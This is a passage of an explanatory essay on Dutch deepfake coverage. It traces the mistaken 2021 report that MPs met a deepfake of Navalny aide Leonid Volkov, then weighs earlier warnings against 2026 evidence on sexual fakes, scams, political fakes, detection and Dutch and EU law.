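The frames nevertheless closely resemble the contents of Duursma's reports. Newspapers often described the danger in the future tense, as he did, and paid more attention to politics than to the sexual fakes that were already harming women. They were less receptive to his neutral vocabulary. When journalists used the term "synthetic media", they often put it in quotation marks, which Neurink interprets as a sign of distrust.

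Two of the last articles in the sample describe the opposite mistake, in which someone took a genuine video for a deepfake. The actor Lykele Muus received a video in which the prime minister, Mark Rutte, told him to go on a date with the sender, and Muus thought it was fake. Newspapers reported this on 23 April 2021, the same day de Volkskrant published its first article about the fake Leonid Volkov in parliament.

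The tone was still gloomy in 2026. Vrij Nederland's *De grens tussen echt en nep is definitief verdwenen* ("The line between real and fake has disappeared for good") profiles Parya Lotfi, whose company DuckDuckGoose detects deepfakes. Like Duursma in 2019, Lotfi uses "deepfake" for fakes meant to deceive, not for funny animal videos. Both also earn money from concern about the subject. The magazine does ask whether her detection tool is itself a risk.

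### The fake Leonid Volkov

On 21 or 22 April 2021 (accounts differ), the foreign affairs committee of the Dutch House of Representatives held a Zoom meeting with a man posing as Leonid Volkov, chief of staff to the jailed Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The impostor was Aleksei Stolyarov, known as Lexus, of the Russian prank duo Vovan and Lexus. He had already fooled politicians in other European countries.

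The deepfake claim began abroad. Rihards Kols, a Latvian politician whom the impostor had deceived, posted a picture that supposedly showed the man he had spoken to. The real Volkov was struck by the likeness and concluded that the impostor had used deepfake technology. The Guardian published this explanation on 22 April, along with Lexus's denial that he had used "filters".

The next evening, de Volkskrant reported that Dutch MPs had met a "deepfake imitation" of Volkov. Parliament had confirmed only that the man was an impostor, and Neurink found that neither the committee nor its staff had used the word "deepfake" in their contact with the newspaper. De Volkskrant showed Duursma the picture from Kols. NL Times' *Dutch MPs in video conference with deep fake imitation of Navalny's Chief* (2021) includes his comments in English. He said, "We all knew this would one day happen," and called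 the imitation very convincing and the work of experts, perhaps state actors.

The picture was convincing because it showed the real Volkov. It came from a 2018 video interview with him, and the pranksters had used it as their Zoom profile picture.

Volkov and the Baltic politicians had made the deepfake claim before de Volkskrant called Duursma, and Neurink reads his comments as a response to that claim, not as a finding of his own. Laurens Verhagen, one of the two journalists who wrote the article, later recalled that Duursma had also been convinced. Either way, Duursma commented firmly on the basis of one still image. A week later, at his request, de Volkskrant added a note that he had seen only the screenshot and no video of the meeting. His advice that people can no longer assume a caller is who he says he is remains sound, since it applies equally to an impostor in make-up.

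Other Dutch media, including NRC, Trouw, RTL Nieuws, NOS and the technology site Tweakers, repeated the story that night and the next morning. Foreign media also repeated it, including Engadget, whose *Dutch politicians were tricked by a deepfake video chat* cited NL Times and de Volkskrant.

Doubts appeared within a day. Verhagen called Theo Gevers, a professor of computer vision in Amsterdam, who said that nobody could tell from a screenshot whether the impostor had used a deepfake. De Volkskrant published a more cautious article on 24 April. On 26 April the pranksters told a Baltic news site that Lexus had only worn make-up, and the next day the Dutch website Raam op Rusland reported this as fact. Most newspapers remained undecided until the pranksters posted a recording of the Dutch meeting on 27 May. Gevers watched it and confirmed that there was no deepfake, and de Volkskrant's headline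 described a badly made-up joker in a bathrobe.

The real Volkov thought "pranksters" was too innocent a word. In DutchNews.nl's *Navalny aide urges politicians to wise up to Kremlin’s use of deepfakes* (2021), he described them as well-paid employees of the Russian government. He recommended asking a suspicious caller to pull at his face or turn round, which might expose a digital mask. But a man in make-up can easily turn round, so this test could have falsely reassured the MPs. Volkov more usefully pointed out that none of the participants had contacted him on social media or looked up his email address. Either check could have exposed the impostor, whatever technique he used.

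The case supports the objection Schellevis had made to Duursma in 2019, that people who want to deceive generally choose the simplest trick.

### Why the mistake lasted

Neurink doubts that alarming coverage of deepfakes created the error, because Dutch journalists took the claim from foreign media and politicians. But Neurink argues in the thesis that this coverage probably helped the claim persist, since the incident was a perfect example of what newspapers had been warning about. Several newspapers used the incident to introduce general articles on the danger of deepfakes. At the time, Jan Broersen, a professor of AI in Utrecht, also blamed hype for the lack of restraint.

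There were also more ordinary causes. Journalists had no footage of the Dutch meeting for weeks. Mark Hendrikman, who wrote the Tweakers article as a freelancer, said he worked alone at weekends and that about one article an hour was considered good. He had trusted de Volkskrant, and thought afterwards that he should have noticed how little its sources knew about deepfakes. He included Duursma in this criticism, saying a trend watcher who experiments with deepfakes was not a good enough source.

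The evidence for these ordinary causes is more direct, because a journalist involved described them, whereas Neurink inferred the influence of earlier coverage from the timing and content of the articles. Both explanations are based on a single case, and Neurink interviewed only two journalists, two years later, when they had forgotten some details.

The lack of footage does not fully explain the delay either. On 29 April the pranksters had posted a recording of a similar call with Ukrainian politicians. Tweakers mentioned it on 1 May, in an article that Hendrikman regarded as a correction. De Volkskrant waited for the Dutch recording because it wanted to be certain, although it had not applied that standard to its original headline.

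De Volkskrant did not retract the first article. Verhagen told Neurink that news keeps developing, that updating every old article would be impractical, and that newspapers should not alter what they have published. In January 2023, after the correction, the website VPNgids still presented the meeting as a successful deepfake, citing the first Volkskrant article. The OECD's incident monitor also has an AI-written entry, *European Politicians Deceived by Deepfake Impersonating Navalny's Chief of Staff* (2021), that attributes the calls to an AI system.

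## How do the warnings and proposed remedies look in 2026?

Duursma was right that fakes would become common and hard to recognize, and his warnings about sexual images and scams have the strongest support. The evidence on politics and trust is more mixed. In experiments, politicians found it harder to dismiss a genuine video than he feared. Of his remedies, looking for visual flaws has held up worst. His doubt that new laws were needed has proved fairly sound, with one important exception.

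### Sexual images and scams

The deepfake report presents pornography as one kind of reputational damage among several, but pornography was probably already the main use of the technology. A Tilburg University press release about the 2021 study by van der Sloot and colleagues, *Deepfakes may in time disrupt society*, cites an estimate that more than 95% of all deepfakes were nonconsensual pornography. In *Een naburig deepfake-recht. Echt?* (2026), Hugenholtz, an emeritus professor of information law in Amsterdam, still considers the great majority of deepfakes pornographic.

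The tools have also become easier to find. In 2019, DeepNude was a separate app. By early 2026, users of the social media platform X could "undress" people with its own AI app, Grok, and share the results there. X then announced that Grok would no longer make sexual images of real people.

Official figures can be incomplete even for the most serious images. In written answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the justice minister confirmed that AI-made images of child sexual abuse were increasing. She relied on a specialist police team's observations and could give no exact figures because nobody recorded the total number of images.

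Duursma's lists of likely victims include politicians, company directors and journalists, but not doctors. In January 2026, Radboudumc, the university hospital in Nijmegen, warned in *Increase in deepfakes also affects healthcare providers* that healthcare staff were increasingly falling victim to deepfakes. It gave no count, but it asked the public to report suspicious videos because it could not intercept them all. Hugenholtz cites a warning from the Dutch doctors' federation KNMG about videos that use well-known doctors to make misleading health claims. Such videos mislead only viewers who still trust what they see, so they support Duursma's warning about deception but count somewhat against his fear that people would stop believing anything.

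Voice fraud has continued too, though the evidence consists of examples. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *New NFI and University of Amsterdam methods for recognizing deepfakes* (2022) mentions fake managers who tell employees to transfer large sums, and fake job applicants who fish for commercial information. The institute's investigator Zeno Geradts also said that synthetic voices were "very difficult to make realistic". He said this three years after the €220,000 phone call, which adds some doubt about whether those fraudsters really used AI. However, a telephone line may hide flaws that a forensic investigator would notice in a good recording.

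### Political fakes

One political fake closely matches Duursma's scenarios. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a video appeared in which President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to call on his country to surrender, but Ukraine kept fighting.

University of Groningen's *What is real and what is fake, and does it even matter?* (2026) reports on a talk by Eva Hofman, a journalist at the Dutch weekly De Groene Amsterdammer. She and her colleagues found that at least two MPs of the anti-immigration party PVV had generated fake images and posted them on the party's Facebook fan pages. They traced 174 prompts to one of the MPs, Maikel Boon, because OpenAI's image generator Sora had left the prompts publicly visible. He had asked for a hyper-realistic photograph of an attractive blonde woman, with a group of darker-skinned young people walking behind and calling to her. Boon did not respond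 to Hofman's questions. In her talk, Hofman also showed a fake picture of the arrest of Frans Timmermans, then leader of the left-wing party GroenLinks-PvdA.

Hofman said that Facebook users reacted to Boon's images as if they were real, but also that many people knew such images were fake and defended them because the images matched their feelings about migration. A fact-check may help people who were fooled, but it makes little difference to people who already know the images are fake. The case also supports Schellevis's view that propagandists prefer simple tricks, since the images were crude. Dutch politicians posted them, not agents of a hostile state.

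The European research project SOLARIS reached a similar conclusion about debunked fakes. Its leader, the philosopher Federica Russo, says in Utrecht University's *Only by juggling different perspectives can we offer a powerful response* that deepfakes influence opinion less by convincing people of falsehoods than by "tweaking" the debate. Even when a video is clearly fake, its images become part of the story. Duursma worried that corrections would come too late, but if Russo is right, even a prompt correction solves only part of the problem. She does not say how large the effect is.

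AlgoSoc's *Not Just Fake News* (2026) reviews recent studies and finds that deepfakes can mislead people, but not necessarily more than false written news or real pictures in a false context. This counts against Duursma's view that the quality of the fakes is the decisive change. The article also describes a use he would welcome. In the 2024 Indian election, politicians made deepfakes of themselves speaking other languages to reach more voters, much as Beckham did in the malaria campaign.

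### The liar's dividend in experiments

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from calling true stories fake. They ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, said something insensitive or embarrassing.

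In four of the experiments, the politician then either gave no response or falsely claimed the report was misinformation. In one version of the claim, the politician stressed that it is hard to know what is true, and in the other, the politician blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

Two of the experiments compared text with video. The table shows how much a false claim raised support compared with no response. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. In this field, 0.2 counts as a medium effect.

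| Experiment | Scandal shown as | Claim that the truth is uncertain | Claim that blames opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Text | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| February 2021 | Video | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| November 2022 | Text | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| November 2022 | Video | No clear effect | +0.14 |

Falsely calling a written report misinformation clearly helped the politician. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read the report without a denial opposed the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who also read a false claim of misinformation. Such claims won some support from voters of the other party and worked better than an apology. Against video, they failed in three of the four comparisons.

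This is good evidence against the strongest form of Duursma's warning, but it isn't conclusive. His own example was a sound recording of Trump and Putin, and the experiments did not test sound alone. They also ended in 2022, and AI video has improved a great deal since. Finally, a politician in the video version had to claim that someone had made a deepfake, which may be harder to believe than a simple denial of a written story.

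The one successful claim against video came from the later experiment, by which time the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. This is worrying because it fits Chesney and Citron's prediction that awareness of deepfakes would increase the liar's dividend. But Schiff and colleagues offer other explanations. The later experiment took place just after the 2022 elections, when party loyalties may have been stronger, and it recruited participants through a different survey company.

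Politicians used this defence before deepfakes were well known, though deepfakes make it more believable. In 2017 the American mayor Jim Fouts dismissed recordings of his offensive remarks as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had authenticated them.

The evidence on general trust is divided. Schiff and colleagues found that false claims of misinformation did not reduce trust in the media. However, only 23–33% of participants who had seen no such claim trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall. AlgoSoc cites early studies in which exposure to deepfakes also lowered people's trust in genuine news. Both findings may be correct, since seeing deepfakes could damage trust more than hearing a politician falsely claim that a story is misinformation.

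Neither finding confirms Duursma's warning about apathy, because people may distrust the news and still care whether a minister is corrupt. AlgoSoc also notes that media credibility had been falling for decades, so a decline in trust is not in itself evidence that deepfakes caused it.

### Proving that a recording is genuine

Duursma's first remedy was controlled capture. An app records the time, place and identity of the phone along with the picture, and secures these data in a blockchain, a database shared by many computers in which nobody can change earlier entries. His example is an app from Truepic. Some of these apps can also detect when a user is filming a screen and refuse to verify the recording.

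Controlled capture does not need a blockchain. Truepic later helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose standard attaches a digitally signed record of a file's origin and editing history. Both methods can help to confirm a recording made with suitable equipment, but a video without such a record is not necessarily fake.

Forensic investigators try to recover similar information afterwards. The Netherlands Forensic Institute described two methods in 2022. The first uses the frequency of the electricity supply, which varies slightly around 50 hertz in the same pattern throughout Europe. Lamps flicker with that frequency, so investigators can compare the flicker in a video's background with the grid's pattern to work out when someone recorded it.

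The second method identifies the camera. Each pixel in a camera's sensor reacts slightly differently to light, which leaves a pattern that works like a fingerprint. George Azzopardi and Guru Swaroop Bennabhaktula, researchers in Groningen, have developed an algorithm that links photographs to cameras from this pattern, and they founded a company to apply it in fields such as insurance and journalism. The method is most useful when investigators know which camera supposedly took the picture, but newsrooms usually don't know this about anonymous clips they find on social media.

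Duursma also suggested life logging, in which politicians, celebrities and business people continuously record what they do so that they always have an alibi. He recognized the main drawback, which is that a court could demand the data and the company storing them could sell them. An alibi also helps only if the fake is supposed to show a particular time and place, which a fake sex video need not do.

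### Detecting fakes

Duursma advised journalists without special software to look closely at hands, teeth, hair and ears, and to check for strange shadows or colours. In 2022 the forensic institute's checklist still included similar clues, such as blurred teeth behind sharp lips and birthmarks that changed position. These clues become less useful as deepfake software improves.

His other advice has lasted better. He told journalists to search for older versions of the footage and to call or email the source. These checks don't depend on how realistic a fake looks, and either could have helped in the Volkov case.

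Duursma also hoped that web browsers would eventually flag or block fakes automatically. He expected software to learn the mannerisms of well-known people, such as the way a politician raises an eyebrow, and detect videos that got them wrong. He admitted that this would protect celebrities better than ordinary citizens, because the software needs many recordings of a person. This is a serious weakness because undressing apps can be used against anyone.

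Detecting deepfakes has become difficult even for Hany Farid, an American computer scientist who specializes in manipulated images. Duursma quotes him comparing Silicon Valley to a biologist who gives the public an interesting virus to see what happens. Farid wanted companies to understand the risks first and introduce such technology more slowly. In Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026), a report from an American radio programme, he now says that he doesn't trust his own eyes and that deepfakes evade tools he created to spot them. If even his tools miss deepfakes, his earlier argument for more care before release becomes stronger.

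Duursma partly foresaw this. He called detection a cat-and-mouse game and wrote that it would never be sufficient. Russo also expects detection software to always lag behind. Imperfect software can still help a platform filter millions of videos, since catching most fakes is better than catching none. It is much less helpful to a judge or an editor who has to decide about one video.

### Platforms and education

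Duursma's remedies included a suggestion from some researchers that platforms scan new videos before publishing them. But he doubted that platforms would act forcefully, because viral fakes bring in advertising money. He also warned that compulsory detection software would favour the largest companies, since small competitors could not afford to develop and maintain it.

European law relies more on action after publication. As Hugenholtz explains, a platform that knows about an illegal deepfake must remove it promptly or lose its legal immunity. Very large platforms must also reduce risks to privacy and other fundamental rights. But a victim may still have to find and report the video, and by then it may already have reached the millions of viewers Duursma worried about.

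Duursma wanted schools, companies and government to add deepfakes to their lessons on media literacy, without making people indifferent to all news. Russo also recommends media literacy and says people should be more careful about what they share publicly. Media literacy lessons can protect people against scams, but are less likely to change the minds of people who knowingly share fake political images.

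### Dutch and European law

In 2019 Duursma questioned whether new laws were necessary, because existing ones already covered defamation, identity fraud and copyright. Van der Sloot and colleagues studied the question for the justice ministry's research centre and concluded that Dutch law was generally adequate but hard to enforce. They based this on a literature review, legal analysis, expert interviews and a comparison with other countries. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the obstacles they considered included time, cost, scale and jurisdiction, and they offered the government and parliament 12 options for regulation.

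In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2023), a letter from the minister for legal protection, the government agreed with both conclusions. It refused MPs' request for a ban on making, offering or using deepfake technology because people could easily evade a general ban, many suppliers were abroad, and the ban could restrict freedom of expression and the arts.

The law on sexual deepfakes became stricter after Van Zwieten described its limits in 2019. Article 139h of the criminal code took effect in 2020, and by 2023 the government considered it a crime under that article even to make or possess a fake sex video without consent. In November 2023 an Amsterdam court applied the article to someone who had made and distributed a fake nude. This is the main exception to Duursma's doubt that new laws would help.

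Enforcement remains difficult. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the government explained that operators of deepfake pornography sites often hide their identity, and that those it can identify are often outside the Netherlands or even the EU. In February 2026, 107 organizations and experts issued a statement against "nudify" apps. In a document published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the government replied that existing law could deal with most of the problem.

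The EU has nevertheless decided to ban undressing apps, which Russo calls a good start. The EU ban is narrower than the one the Dutch government rejected in 2023, so it is less of a threat to legitimate uses, but the problem of foreign suppliers remains. Dutch MPs have asked how the ban would work in practice and who would enforce it (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

The EU's AI Act also contains two labelling duties. People who use AI professionally must disclose that a deepfake is artificial, and companies that provide the software must mark its output so that other software can recognize it. The Act as adopted in 2024 scheduled both duties for August 2026, so there has been little time to see whether they work. The disclosure duty does not apply to private individuals, and fraudsters have a reason to ignore it. The marking duty could reach further, because it applies to the software's maker and does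 not depend on the user's honesty.

A Dutch bill would go further by giving everyone a right, related to copyright, over deepfakes of themselves. The liberal MP Rosemarijn Dral published the proposal on 30 October 2025. According to the text on the government's consultation site, Internetconsultatie.nl, nobody could make, copy or sell such a deepfake without that person's permission. The right would last until 70 years after death. According to the explanatory notes on the same site, present protection is not clear, coherent or familiar enough to citizens.

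Hugenholtz thinks the bill mainly serves celebrities and the entertainment industry, because it treats a person's likeness as something to license. He thinks compensation based on a lost licence fee would be of little benefit to most victims. He also notes that the bill covers only fakes that someone could mistake for reality, which could exclude a sex video of a famous person that nobody believes is real. In its consultation response, *Consultatiereactie op "Naburig recht deepfakes van personen"* (2025), Offlimits, a Dutch organization that combats online abuse, welcomes the signal that deepfakes need consent but has reservations about the new right.

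These are strong objections, though the bill's supporters are right that the current law is unclear. Victims must now choose between portrait rights, privacy law, criminal law and a general claim for damages, and portrait rights do not cover a cloned voice. But a clearer right would not help victims identify an anonymous website operator.

Dral lost her seat in the election, and the January 2026 coalition agreement mentions deepfakes but not her bill. *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands* (Hugenholtz, June 2026) still treated the Dutch plan and a similar Danish one as proposals.
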